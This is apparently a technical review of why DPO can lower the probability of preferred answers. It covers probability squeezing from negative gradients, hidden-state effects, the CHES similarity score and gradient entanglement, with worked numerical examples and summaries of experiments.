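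$$p_i > S - p_y$$

The sum of squares $S$ measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals the chance that two independent draws give the same answer, and it ranges from $1/V$ when all $V$ answers are equally likely to 1 when one answer has all the probability. If the target being pushed down is likely, the threshold is low or negative, so many answers can gain probability. If the target is very unlikely, the threshold is close to $S$, and in a concentrated distribution few answers exceed it.

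### A likely target and an unlikely one

In the running example, take one step with $h = 1$ that pushes down the disfavoured answer and leaves out the push on the preferred one:

| | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Disfavoured (target) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.45 | +0.45 | 0.66 |

The target loses 0.21 in probability, and nearly all of it goes to the third answer. The preferred answer gains nothing, because its logit rises by only a ninth as much as the third answer's.

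With a much smaller step, $h = 0.1$, the preferred answer would rise slightly, from 0.0500 to 0.0504. Here $S$ is 0.455 and the threshold is −0.045, so both remaining answers gain to first order. At $h = 1$, the preferred answer falls to 0.0495 because the third answer's growth increases the denominator during the step. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) gives a similar first-order formula for a type of distillation and also limits its claims about direction to the first-order term.

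The second example has four answers, and the target is so unlikely that the model would hardly ever give it. Again $h = 1$:

| | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.680 |
| Second answer | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.252 |
| Third answer | 0.0999 | +0.0999 | 0.069 |
| Target | 0.0001 | −0.9999 | 0.00002 |

The most likely answer gains 0.080 in probability, about 800 times the target's probability before the step. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second and third answers, which lose 0.048 and 0.031 even though their logits rise. Only the most likely answer is above the threshold of 0.46.

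The effect continues after the target has almost disappeared, because the changes in the other logits don't depend on $p_y$. Taking the same step five times in all raises the most likely answer's probability to 0.97 and lowers the target's to about two in a hundred million. The later steps therefore mostly move probability from the other two answers to the most likely one.

### What is proved and what is a trend

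Ren and Sutherland prove that, for this classifier, a negative step of any size always lowers the target's probability and raises the probability of whichever other answer was most likely before the step. The target's logit is the only one that falls, so the target must lose probability relative to every other answer. The logit of the most likely other answer rises the most, so that answer's probability must grow.

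They describe three further patterns as trends:

- Likely answers tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it.
- A more concentrated distribution causes stronger squeezing, and in the extreme every answer except the most likely one loses probability.
- An unlikely target makes the squeezing worse.

The first-order condition makes these trends precise for small steps. Suppose the target's probability is negligible and the most likely answer has probability $q$. Then $S$ is at least $q^2$, and no other answer can have probability above $1-q$. If $q$ exceeds about 0.62, $q^2$ is larger than $1-q$, so every other answer is below $S$ and loses probability. Ren and Sutherland note that pretrained models commonly concentrate their predictions on a few tokens.

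As stated in the paper, the second guarantee also says that the lost probability goes largely to the most likely answer. The proof shows only that this answer gains probability. In the paper's own analysis of the case where all answers are equally likely, the other answers gain equal shares of the probability the target loses.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) restates the two guarantees and explains the effect through the curvature of the loss. It tracks the residual, the difference between the current probabilities and a distribution that gives the target all the probability. An ordinary training step shrinks the residual, while a negative step enlarges it, fastest in the directions of highest curvature. In the four-answer example, the direction of highest curvature shifts probability between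 the 0.6 and 0.3 answers and hardly involves the target. This is why so much probability moves between answers the step was not meant to affect.

All these results concern a single softmax with fixed features. In a language model, each position of an answer has its own softmax, so the guarantees apply to the next token after a given text. They don't imply that the most likely complete answer becomes more likely.

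### Why off-policy pairs invite strong squeezing

An off-policy disfavoured answer may contain tokens that the model being trained would almost never choose, and DPO pushes them down at nearly full strength. These tokens are in the same situation as the target in the four-answer example.

The strength would be very different if training lowered the probability itself instead of its logarithm. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes squeezing with the gradient of the probability, which changes the other logits by

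$$\Delta z_k = h\,p_y\,p_k$$

If the loss used $p_y$ instead of its logarithm, likely answers would still receive the largest increase, but the factor $p_y$ in the gradient would make the whole step small when the target is unlikely. In the four-answer example, the leading logit would rise by 0.00006 instead of 0.6, and the squeezing would almost disappear. In the running example, where the target starts at 0.50, the step would shrink only by half. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by $p_y$, which cancels this factor. The DPO and SFT losses both use log-probabilities.

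Sampling from the model restores the factor $p_y$ on average. A token with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 draws, so a method that only pushes down freshly sampled tokens will rarely push it down. The average push on that token is $p_y$ times the gradient of its log-probability, and this product equals the gradient of the probability itself. Policy-gradient methods rely on the same relation. Ren and Sutherland suggest that weaker squeezing partly explains why online DPO often works better than DPO on fixed pairs, although they expect online sampling to have other benefits too.

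On-policy answers lose some of this protection if training reuses them. Each push makes a disfavoured token less likely, so a token that starts with a probability of 0.50 may already be rare when later passes through the same pairs push it down again.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that the damping from DPO's scaling factor, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, is often too weak for disfavoured answers that the model already separates easily. At the start of training, the factor is the same for an answer with probability $10^{-40}$ as for one with probability 0.5, so it gives no protection.

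It also gives little protection later if $\beta$ is small. Five steps in the four-answer example lower the target's log-probability by about 8.4. If nothing else contributed to the margin, the factor at $\beta = 0.1$ would fall from $0.5\beta$ to $0.3\beta$, so most of the push would remain.

### Tests on small classifiers

Ren and Sutherland checked the analysis on a classifier with 50 classes, five random features and random starting weights. They took one step with a learning rate of 0.5 in each setting, and then repeated the test with 1,000 classes:

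| Starting distribution | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 classes, each near 0.02 | A random class | The other classes share the target's loss evenly |
| 50 classes, with classes 5 to 11 likely | Class 11, the most likely | Classes 6, 9 and 10 gain, and most others barely change |
| The same | Class 42, at about $10^{-5}$ | Class 11 gains a lot, and all others fall, including 6, 9 and 10 |
| 1,000 classes | An unlikely class | The same pattern, but stronger |

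The updates in the second and third rows start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, so the difference between them comes only from the choice of target. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gain probability when the target is the most likely class, but lose it when the target already had almost no probability.

The 1,000-class result is weaker evidence that a large vocabulary makes squeezing worse, because longer feature vectors may have increased the effective step size, $h$, as Ren and Sutherland suggest. The number of classes affects the first-order formula only through $S$, and adding thousands of very unlikely classes would barely change $S$. If squeezing is stronger in language models, their concentrated predictions and the step size are more likely reasons than vocabulary size itself.

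In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reran the same kinds of setting and describe their results as a replication. For the unlikely target, however, they report a largest change of only about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas the probability of the most likely class rose sharply in the original run. This may be because the most likely class already had almost all the probability in their version. In that case, squeezing can still lower the logarithms of the other probabilities, but it can't move much probability because the other classes have so little.

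Luo and colleagues imitated the usual training sequence using a classifier with three classes and 1,000 features. They first trained it on class 0 for ten passes, to stand in for SFT, and then pushed down the probability of class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and only class 0 gained. If class 0 represents the preferred answer, this run shows squeezing without likelihood displacement, although Luo and colleagues treat the two as the same thing. Squeezing raised the probability of class 0 because the class that SFT favoured was also the most likely one.

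*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tests the same contrast on a language model, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with only one group of tokens at a time. Pushing down unlikely tokens lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, while pushing down likely tokens raised it. This agrees with the classifier results, although entropy doesn't show which token gained probability. The paper also gives an exception for likely tokens. When three tokens have probabilities of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40, pushing down the 0.40 token slightly lowers the entropy, to first order.

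### The most likely tokens during DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran their DPO experiments with the same models, data and types of answer as their SFT experiments. In many runs, the probability of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell. The probability of the disfavoured answers fell faster, so the margin kept widening.

The rewordings behaved as expected from the influence kernel. The disfavoured answer fell fastest, followed by its rewordings, then the rewordings of the preferred answer, and finally the preferred answer itself, which training was directly pushing up. The rewordings thus seemed to receive weaker versions of the downward push on the disfavoured answer and the upward push on the preferred one.

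Those pushes don't easily explain why unrelated sentences and scrambled text also lost probability, since these texts resemble neither answer in the pair. Their probability fell much faster during DPO than during SFT at the same learning rate, which Ren takes as a sign of a general downward pressure from squeezing.

To find where the probability went, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. They added these values over each answer and averaged the sums over the prompts. Within eight passes of DPO, the average rose from −113 to −63. This increase of 50 was larger than the preferred answers' gain of about 40 during SFT.

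If the answers had 100 tokens each, this increase would mean that the most likely token's typical probability at each position rose from about 0.32 to 0.53. Most alternatives would become less likely, so a fixed answer containing several of them would lose a lot of log-probability.

The measurement supports the prediction that distributions become more concentrated, but it doesn't track individual tokens, because the researchers chose whichever token was most likely at each check. The sum could therefore rise even if a different token became the most likely at some positions. The guarantee concerns the token that was most likely before the step, so a direct test would fix the leading tokens at the start and follow them through training.

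Predictions normally become somewhat more concentrated even in training without a negative gradient, as they did during SFT. But the sum for the most likely tokens changed faster during DPO, and this difference is better evidence for an effect of the negative gradient than the increase in concentration alone.

Mouiche and Bahi found a similar pattern on Pythia 410M with Anthropic-HH. During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the disfavoured answers by 26.35, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the disfavoured answers that training was meant to suppress.

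The size of the effect varied with the model and the dataset. On Anthropic-HH, the preferred answers fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Model size alone can't explain the difference between these two models, because they are about the same size. In the LLaMA-7B run on Anthropic-HH, the disfavoured answers fell by only 0.88, so the negative gradient had little effect. That run therefore doesn't show that LLaMA-7B would resist squeezing under a stronger negative gradient.

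Luo and colleagues also tracked the most confident responses of GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B on two other preference datasets. These responses became more likely under ordinary DPO, but not with the modified optimiser described in the section on remedies.

### Faster decay after longer SFT

SFT before DPO can create the conditions for squeezing. It makes the model's predictions more concentrated and, if it continues long enough, makes the disfavoured answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland compared DPO runs that followed zero, one and ten passes of SFT. They used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO, so a change in step size can't explain a difference between the runs.

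The tracked answers lost probability faster during DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the disfavoured answers starting from a lower probability in a more concentrated distribution. The Reddit experiment in *From r to Q* is consistent with this.

The comparison is consistent with the squeezing account, but other effects of longer SFT could also explain the result. Longer SFT makes the preferred answers more likely, so they have more probability to lose. It also changes the hidden features and the influence kernel, which might make DPO move all predictions faster, regardless of the disfavoured answer's starting probability. A cleaner test would change only that probability. Training on both answers before DPO comes closer to such a test, and the section on remedies examines the results.

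### From concentrated predictions to repeated phrases

Ren and Sutherland connect squeezing with the repetitive text that language models sometimes produce, which Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. If training repeatedly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, the model has fewer plausible ways to continue a sentence and may get stuck repeating a common phrase. Ren gives two examples from models trained with DPO. One output contains repeated thanks to the user, and the other contains a long series of questions that all begin "What if it makes you".

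The rise from −113 to −63 doesn't measure this kind of output. The researchers recorded the most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, given that answer's earlier tokens (teacher forcing), so the recorded tokens need not form a sentence. In free generation, the model predicts each token from the prompt and its own earlier choices, and may soon reach a context that never appeared in the measurement.

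Ren also recorded the most likely token at each position in a scrambled text, and the log-probabilities of these tokens rose during DPO as they had along the preferred answer. Predictions therefore become more concentrated even outside good answers, which makes the link between squeezing and repetition more plausible. But concentrated predictions don't always lead to repetition, since a model can be confident about each word of a varied and correct answer. The examples show that repetition occurs after DPO, but they don't show how much of it comes from squeezing. To find out, researchers would have to count repeated phrases in sampled outputs at several points in a run and compare the counts with the concentration of the predictions.

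Among third answers, squeezing favours whatever the model already gave a high probability, which may be a good answer, a bad one or a common phrase. Ren and Sutherland point out that the most likely tokens needn't form a response that anyone would prefer.

### When the two pushes cancel

The squeezing calculations so far have left out the preferred answer. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, adding the positive push on the preferred answer cancels the terms in $p$, as in the run that stopped early. Only the two answers' own logits then change, and the squeezing disappears because the cancelled terms caused it.

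In the four-answer example, suppose the third answer, at 0.0999, is the preferred one. Adding its positive push reverses the result for the most likely answer:

| | Before | Negative push only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.512 |
| Second answer | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| Preferred | 0.0999 | 0.069 | 0.232 |
| Disfavoured | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |

With both pushes, the first two answers lose the same proportion of their probability, and the preferred answer's probability more than doubles. So an unlikely target is not enough on its own to cause squeezing when the preferred answer follows the same text.

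Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit and credit Razin and colleagues with the same point. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the two texts differ enough, and leave the details of how the pushes interact to future work. According to Ren, Razin and colleagues also object that a one-step analysis can't capture the full dynamics, which build up over many steps.

The pushes cancel less in longer answers. Ren uses a pair that begins "I think" and "I don't believe". If each word is one token, the pushes on "I" cancel completely because both answers start with it. At the next position the preceding text is still the same, so only the logits of "think" and "don't" change. After that, the preceding texts differ, so there is no positive push in the same context to cancel the negative push on "believe". Some cancellation can still occur if the model treats the two contexts as similar.

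Squeezing could build up over a long answer and over thousands of pairs. Ren proposes that training on a preferred answer pushes its probability up strongly, while training on its disfavoured partner pushes it down more weakly. In his account, negative gradients from all the other pairs add many small downward pushes, which eventually outweigh the upward one. He assumes that positive pushes from other pairs are too local to matter. The proposal fits the observed fall in both answers' probabilities, but it depends on the sum of thousands of small influences that the researchers didn't measure separately.

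Ren tested the accumulation on a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features. He generated preferred and disfavoured sequences of equal length from random tokens. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Training on both, with equal and opposite learning rates, made the predictions more concentrated, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

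The experiment shows that paired pushes can make predictions more concentrated, but squeezing may not be the cause. Because the sequences are random, the paired updates move logits up and down at random. This tends to spread the logits apart over time, and a wider spread makes a softmax more concentrated even if the terms in $p$ cancel exactly. A control in which both tokens of every pair follow the same context would help separate the two explanations.

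Accumulation across different contexts also can't explain the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues. In those experiments, both pushes had the same context at every step, and the preferred token still lost probability. The explanation has to involve the network's changing features or the way its logits share parameters, which the account based on hidden states and unembeddings addresses.

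## When the two answers are similar: the role of internal representations

When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained probability, which squeezing can't explain. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that training also changes the vector from which the model computes all its logits. A change that separates "No" from "Never" can then raise "Yes" as a side effect.

### Letting the hidden state move

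A language model computes a hidden state, a vector $h$, from the text so far. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_v$, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product $z_v = \langle W_v, h\rangle$. The classifier used to analyse squeezing has fixed features and a trainable output layer, so it is like a language model in which $h$ is fixed and only the unembeddings are trained.

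Razin and colleagues let both change. They use the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden state of every text as a vector that training can adjust directly, and ignores the layers that normally compute it. The model therefore omits the fact that a real network can rarely change the hidden state for one text without changing it for others. The analysis also takes the limit of very small training steps, where the loss never rises, so any fall in the preferred answer's probability counts as displacement.

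Take a pair of single tokens with unembeddings $W_+$ (preferred) and $W_-$ (disfavoured). A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. It also adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_+$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_-$. Leaving out a common positive factor, the logits change as follows:

| Token | Effect of moving the hidden state | Effect of moving the unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | $\langle W_+, W_+ - W_-\rangle$ | $+\lVert h\rVert^2$ |
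| Disfavoured | $\langle W_-, W_+ - W_-\rangle$ | $-\lVert h\rVert^2$ |
| Any third token $z$ | $\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle$ | 0 |

In the influence decomposition, this corresponds to the kernel $K = \lVert h\rVert^2 I + WW^\top$, where the rows of $W$ are the unembeddings. The first term, $\lVert h\rVert^2 I$, lets each token's logit change separately, as in the earlier examples. The second term, $WW^\top$, links the tokens to one another and is present only if the hidden state can change. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is fixed, training on a single pair of tokens never lowers the preferred token's probability.

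Their Theorem 2 gives the change for a third token:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x) = g\,\big(\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle + c\big)$$

Here $g$ is positive (for DPO it equals $\beta(1-a)$), and $c$ is the same for every third token. The third tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore those whose unembeddings align best with $W_+ - W_-$. This ranking doesn't depend on a token's starting probability, whereas squeezing favours tokens that were already likely. However, the same gain in log-probability adds more probability to a token that started out more likely.

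### Why "Yes" can gain

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this works. Let the unembeddings be (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", so the first coordinate runs from negative words to positive ones. Suppose training changes only the hidden state.

"No" minus "Never" is (1, 0.2). Both words are negative, but "Never" is more strongly negative, so the direction from "Never" to "No" is a positive one. Moving the hidden state by one unit of this difference changes the logits by −0.96 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". With $\beta = 0.1$ and the original model as the reference:

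| Steps | No (preferred) | Never (disfavoured) | Yes (third) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.595 |

The loss falls because the logit of "Never" drops faster than that of "No". But after two steps, the model answers "Yes" 85% of the time. If each token had its own logit and training only pushed down "Never", squeezing would instead favour "No", which was the most likely token at the start.

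Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but earlier research found that directions among them often correspond to aspects of meaning. Razin and colleagues use this to explain how probability can move to a word with the opposite meaning. They also found that $W_+ - W_-$ often has a relatively large component at right angles to $W_+$. A token can gain probability by aligning with that component, even if it doesn't resemble the preferred token.

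The example omits the updates to the unembeddings, which would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged. If the logits come only from these three unembeddings, the starting probabilities require a hidden state of about (0.23, 13.0), whose squared length is 169. The omitted updates would then outweigh the effect shown in the table, unless the hidden state moved more than 200 times as fast as the unembeddings. In a real network, the hidden state may move much faster than a single free vector would, because changes in all the earlier layers move it. The example shows only the direction of one of the two effects, so experiments are needed to find out which is larger in practice.

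### When the preferred token loses probability

Theorem 1 concerns the preferred token itself. In its exact form, with $\pi_+$, $\pi_-$ and $\pi_z$ for the current probabilities,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_+ = g\Big[\,U - (1-\pi_+ + \pi_-)\,\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_z \pi_z\,\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big]$$

$$U = (1-\pi_+)\lVert W_+\rVert^2 + \pi_-\lVert W_-\rVert^2 + (1-\pi_+ + \pi_-)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

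The sum runs over all third tokens. $U$ is never negative, so only the other two terms can lower the preferred token's probability. The first of these is large when the two unembeddings have a high inner product. Razin and colleagues use this term to make precise the intuition that similar answers cause displacement. The other is large when the unembeddings of likely third tokens align with the difference between those two unembeddings. At the start of the example, leaving out the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ part, the bracket is $0.356 - 0.4 - 0.1 = -0.144$, so "No" loses probability from the first step.

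Two tokens' vectors can have a high inner product without being nearly identical. If $W_+$ and $W_-$ were equal, their difference would be zero and the hidden state wouldn't move. "Never" lowers "No" because its vector points in much the same direction and is longer. Its inner product with "No" is 2, while the squared length of "No" is only 1.04. Displacement also requires a third token whose probability can rise. If the pair held all the probability, widening the margin would raise the preferred token's probability.

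The third-token term can cause displacement even when the two tokens in the pair have opposite meanings. Suppose the developer instead trains the same model to prefer "No" over "Yes". The difference is now (−2, 0.2), and a unit step changes the logits by +2.04 for "No", +4 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The probability of "No" rises from 0.85 to 0.88 a quarter of the way through the first unit step. It then falls to 0.70 after one full step and 0.25 after two, as "Never" takes up nearly all the rest.

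This follows the same pattern as the measured runs in which OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", where the preferred token's probability also rose before it fell. A token can overtake the preferred one if it extends further along the difference. Whether this is harmless depends on what the token means.

### What other training pairs add

Most datasets contain thousands of pairs. Razin and colleagues show that, for single-token answers, training on a pair for one prompt affects the answers to another prompt in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. For the Persona prompts they used, these inner products were all positive in all three models.

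When the inner product is positive, training on the other pair also pushes up that pair's preferred token on this prompt. A third answer may therefore be the preferred answer to a different prompt in the dataset. Ren and Sutherland saw something similar during SFT, when answers to other training questions became more likely.

Training on another pair directly pushes the preferred token down if that pair lists it as disfavoured. The token can also lose probability when it is on neither side of the other pair. This happens if the other pair's preferred token is already more likely on this prompt than its disfavoured one, because raising the likelier token adds more to the softmax's denominator than lowering the other removes. This may explain why Tajwar and colleagues observed larger falls with more training examples.

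### From single tokens to long answers

In a long answer, the model predicts each token from a different hidden state. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which it predicts token $k$ of the preferred answer, and define $h^-_k$ likewise for the disfavoured answer. Theorem 3 assumes a single training pair whose answers begin with different tokens. It keeps the unembedding terms from Theorem 1 for that first token and adds a new quantity. The larger this quantity is, the more the preferred answer tends to fall:

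$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle - \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

With single tokens, the unembeddings matter because training moves a hidden state that both tokens share. With long answers, the hidden states matter instead. Once two answers diverge, they no longer share hidden states, and in this theoretical model those states move independently. But every position uses the same unembeddings, so a step that changes them at one position also affects other positions, in proportion to the inner product of the two positions' hidden states. Displacement can therefore occur in long answers even when the hidden states are fixed, which is impossible for a single pair of tokens.

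The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions at the two positions. Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They therefore set every coefficient to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k, \quad H^- = \sum_k h^-_k$$

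The score is positive when the sum for the disfavoured answer extends further in the direction of $H^+$ than $H^+$ itself does. "Never" has the same relation to "No" in the single-token example. If the preferred answer's hidden states sum to (10, 0), some possible scores are:

| Disfavoured answer | Sum of its hidden states | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a different direction | (2, 9) | −80 |
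| Similar, about equally long | (9, 4) | −10 |
| Identical to the preferred answer | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Similar direction, twice as many tokens | (18, 8) | +80 |

The score doesn't perfectly rank pairs by the harm they can do. A pair of identical answers scores 0, higher than most dissimilar pairs, but can't cause displacement because its two gradients cancel.

Setting the coefficients to 1 also discards information about the model's confidence. Suppose the same token comes next at two positions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 at each, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens. The coefficient is then about 0.25. If both probabilities are 0.99, it is at most 0.0002. The CHES score therefore gives full weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, even though they have little effect in the theorem.

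### The effect of length on the score

Razin and colleagues noticed that the disfavoured answer is often longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs and often shorter in low-scoring pairs. This is because current models tend to produce hidden states that point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different answers were positive.

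A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If every inner product had the same positive value $c$, an answer pair of lengths $L^+$ and $L^-$ would have a score of

$$c\,L^+\,(L^- - L^+)$$

If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the disfavoured one has 200, the score is $10{,}000c$. Swapping the labels changes it to $-20{,}000c$, although the texts are as similar as before.

The score depends partly on answer length, which researchers may not want when they use it to select training data. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum of hidden states with its average. Under this version, the twice-as-long answer in the table above gets the same score as the similar answer of equal length. They used it on the refusal dataset, where pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

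### Testing the score

To test whether CHES predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues computed the score for every pair in UltraFeedback, which takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. They formed five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They trained a separate model with DPO on each subset and measured the average change in the log-probability of its preferred answers, repeating each run three times.

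The CHES ranking matched the displacement ranking exactly for every model. Preferred answers lost the most log-probability in the subset with the highest CHES scores and gained log-probability in the subset with the lowest.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: the normalised edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, and the inner product of the two answers' final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement. The preferred answers gained log-probability in nearly all the subsets chosen by these measures, and the few falls were small. Razin and colleagues report similar findings for CHES on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

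The test is good evidence that the score identifies pairs whose own preferred answers will become less likely. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the unnormalised score depends so much on length. A longer disfavoured answer has more tokens to push down, which might cause displacement largely regardless of the direction of the hidden states. Neither rival measure controls for length. Ranking the pairs by difference in length alone would show how much the hidden states add to the prediction.

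Training on each subset separately also prevents pairs with different scores from influencing one another. It therefore doesn't show whether a high-scoring pair in an ordinary run mainly lowers the probability of its own preferred answer or does more harm on other prompts. The refusal experiments provide better evidence on this, because removing high-scoring pairs changed what the model wrote.

Razin and colleagues call for further study of whether the CHES score is useful in general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign. So far, the evidence for CHES comes mostly from their own experiments. Later work has more often developed the same intuition in a different form. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), for example, proposes an update that starts from the preferred answer's gradient and removes the part that would also make the disfavoured answer more likely.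 To first order, this update raises the probability of the preferred answer without raising that of the disfavoured one.

### Answers that differ by one token

Before CHES, Pal and colleagues had a more specific explanation for pairs with a small edit distance. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rework the argument under the same assumptions in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. For two answers of equal length that differ only in one token in the middle, a DPO step affects the preferred answer differently before, at and after that token.

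Before the first token where the answers differ, both have the same tokens in the same contexts, so the two pushes cancel. At that token, the preferred option gains probability, as in the earlier single-token example with separate logits.

After the token where the two answers differ, both continue with the same words, but in different contexts. DPO pushes each of these later tokens up in the preferred context and down in the disfavoured one, in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the token in that context. This explanation relies on the assumption that the model predicts the shared continuation more confidently after the preferred token than after the disfavoured one. The downward push is then larger, and it carries over to the preferred answer because the contexts are so similar.

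Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred token and 0.7 after the disfavoured one, and a single alternative has the remaining probability in each case. If a step changes the logits in both contexts equally, the word's logit changes by $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ per unit step and the alternative's by +0.2. The word's log-probability in the preferred answer therefore falls by 0.04 per unit step.

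This loss is small, but it recurs at every later position. If the two differing tokens were equally likely at the start, the gain at their position is 1 per unit step, so more than 25 later tokens with this loss make the whole preferred answer less likely. Displacement then comes almost entirely from the tokens the two answers share.

The calculation also suggests that alternative tokens gain probability if they were more plausible after the disfavoured token than after the preferred one. A third answer that begins like the preferred answer but then continues differently is likely to gain probability.

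All of this depends on the assumption about confidence, because the shared words would gain probability if the model were more confident of the continuation after the disfavoured token. The argument also covers only pairs with nearly identical wording. Razin and colleagues accept that small edit distances can cause displacement in controlled settings, but their test on UltraFeedback shows that edit distance predicts displacement poorly for ordinary pairs. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar hidden states.

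### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues also give a condition that applies to any network and any pair. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. To first order, a DPO step on the pair produces the changes

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-) \approx C\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \lVert g_-\rVert^2\big)$$

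where $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate and DPO's scaling factor. Each change depends on the other answer's gradient, a dependence that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ | Preferred | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
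| Above $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The margin grows in every case because its change is $C\lVert g_+ - g_-\rVert^2$. The case in the last row is a concern for safety training because a harmful disfavoured answer can become more likely while the loss falls.

Yuan and colleagues found that the disfavoured answer often had the longer gradient, which makes displacement more likely. If $g_-$ is twice as long as $g_+$, the preferred answer's log-probability falls whenever the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.5. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both answers tended to fall, and moved up and down together from step to step.

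The "No" and "Never" example fits the second row. When only the hidden state is trainable, the inner product of the two gradients is 0.167, which lies between their squared lengths of 0.023 for "No" and 1.35 for "Never". Both words lose probability, and "Never" loses more. The CHES score approximates the same comparison using hidden states in place of full gradients, so it doesn't require computing a gradient for each answer.

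The two papers seem to disagree about single tokens because they make different assumptions about the hidden state. Yuan and colleagues hold it fixed and prove that a pair of single tokens then behaves as intended. If the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, the inner product is $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, and a negative inner product always satisfies the condition. When the hidden state can move, the inner product gains a term that depends on the unembeddings and can be positive. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but the one-token measurements show that the fixed-state assumption can fail badly.

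### A test with added words

Yuan and colleagues tested their account by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer gave the correct sentiment and the disfavoured answer the wrong one. They varied only the words that followed:

| Preferred answer | Its log-probability during DPO |
|---|---|
| "Positive" | Rises |
| "Positive sentiment" | Falls |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | Falls further |

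For the one-word answers, the cosine between the two gradients soon became negative. For the longer answers, it was positive and grew with the number of shared words. In another format, the researchers compared the gradients of individual tokens. The inner product of the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was negative, while the gradients for identical words in the two answers were strongly aligned, with some cosines near 1. These results support the claim that shared words cause the fall.

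The results fit the formal condition less well. In both formats with added words, the inner product stayed below the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient, so the preferred answer's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

The other training pairs could also be responsible. The condition describes a step on a single pair, but this dataset uses the same two answers for every tweet, so "Positive sentiment" is preferred for some tweets and rejected for others, depending on their sentiment. Razin and colleagues identify such contradictions as one reason the preferred answer's probability can fall. Measuring how each pair in a batch affects each preferred answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

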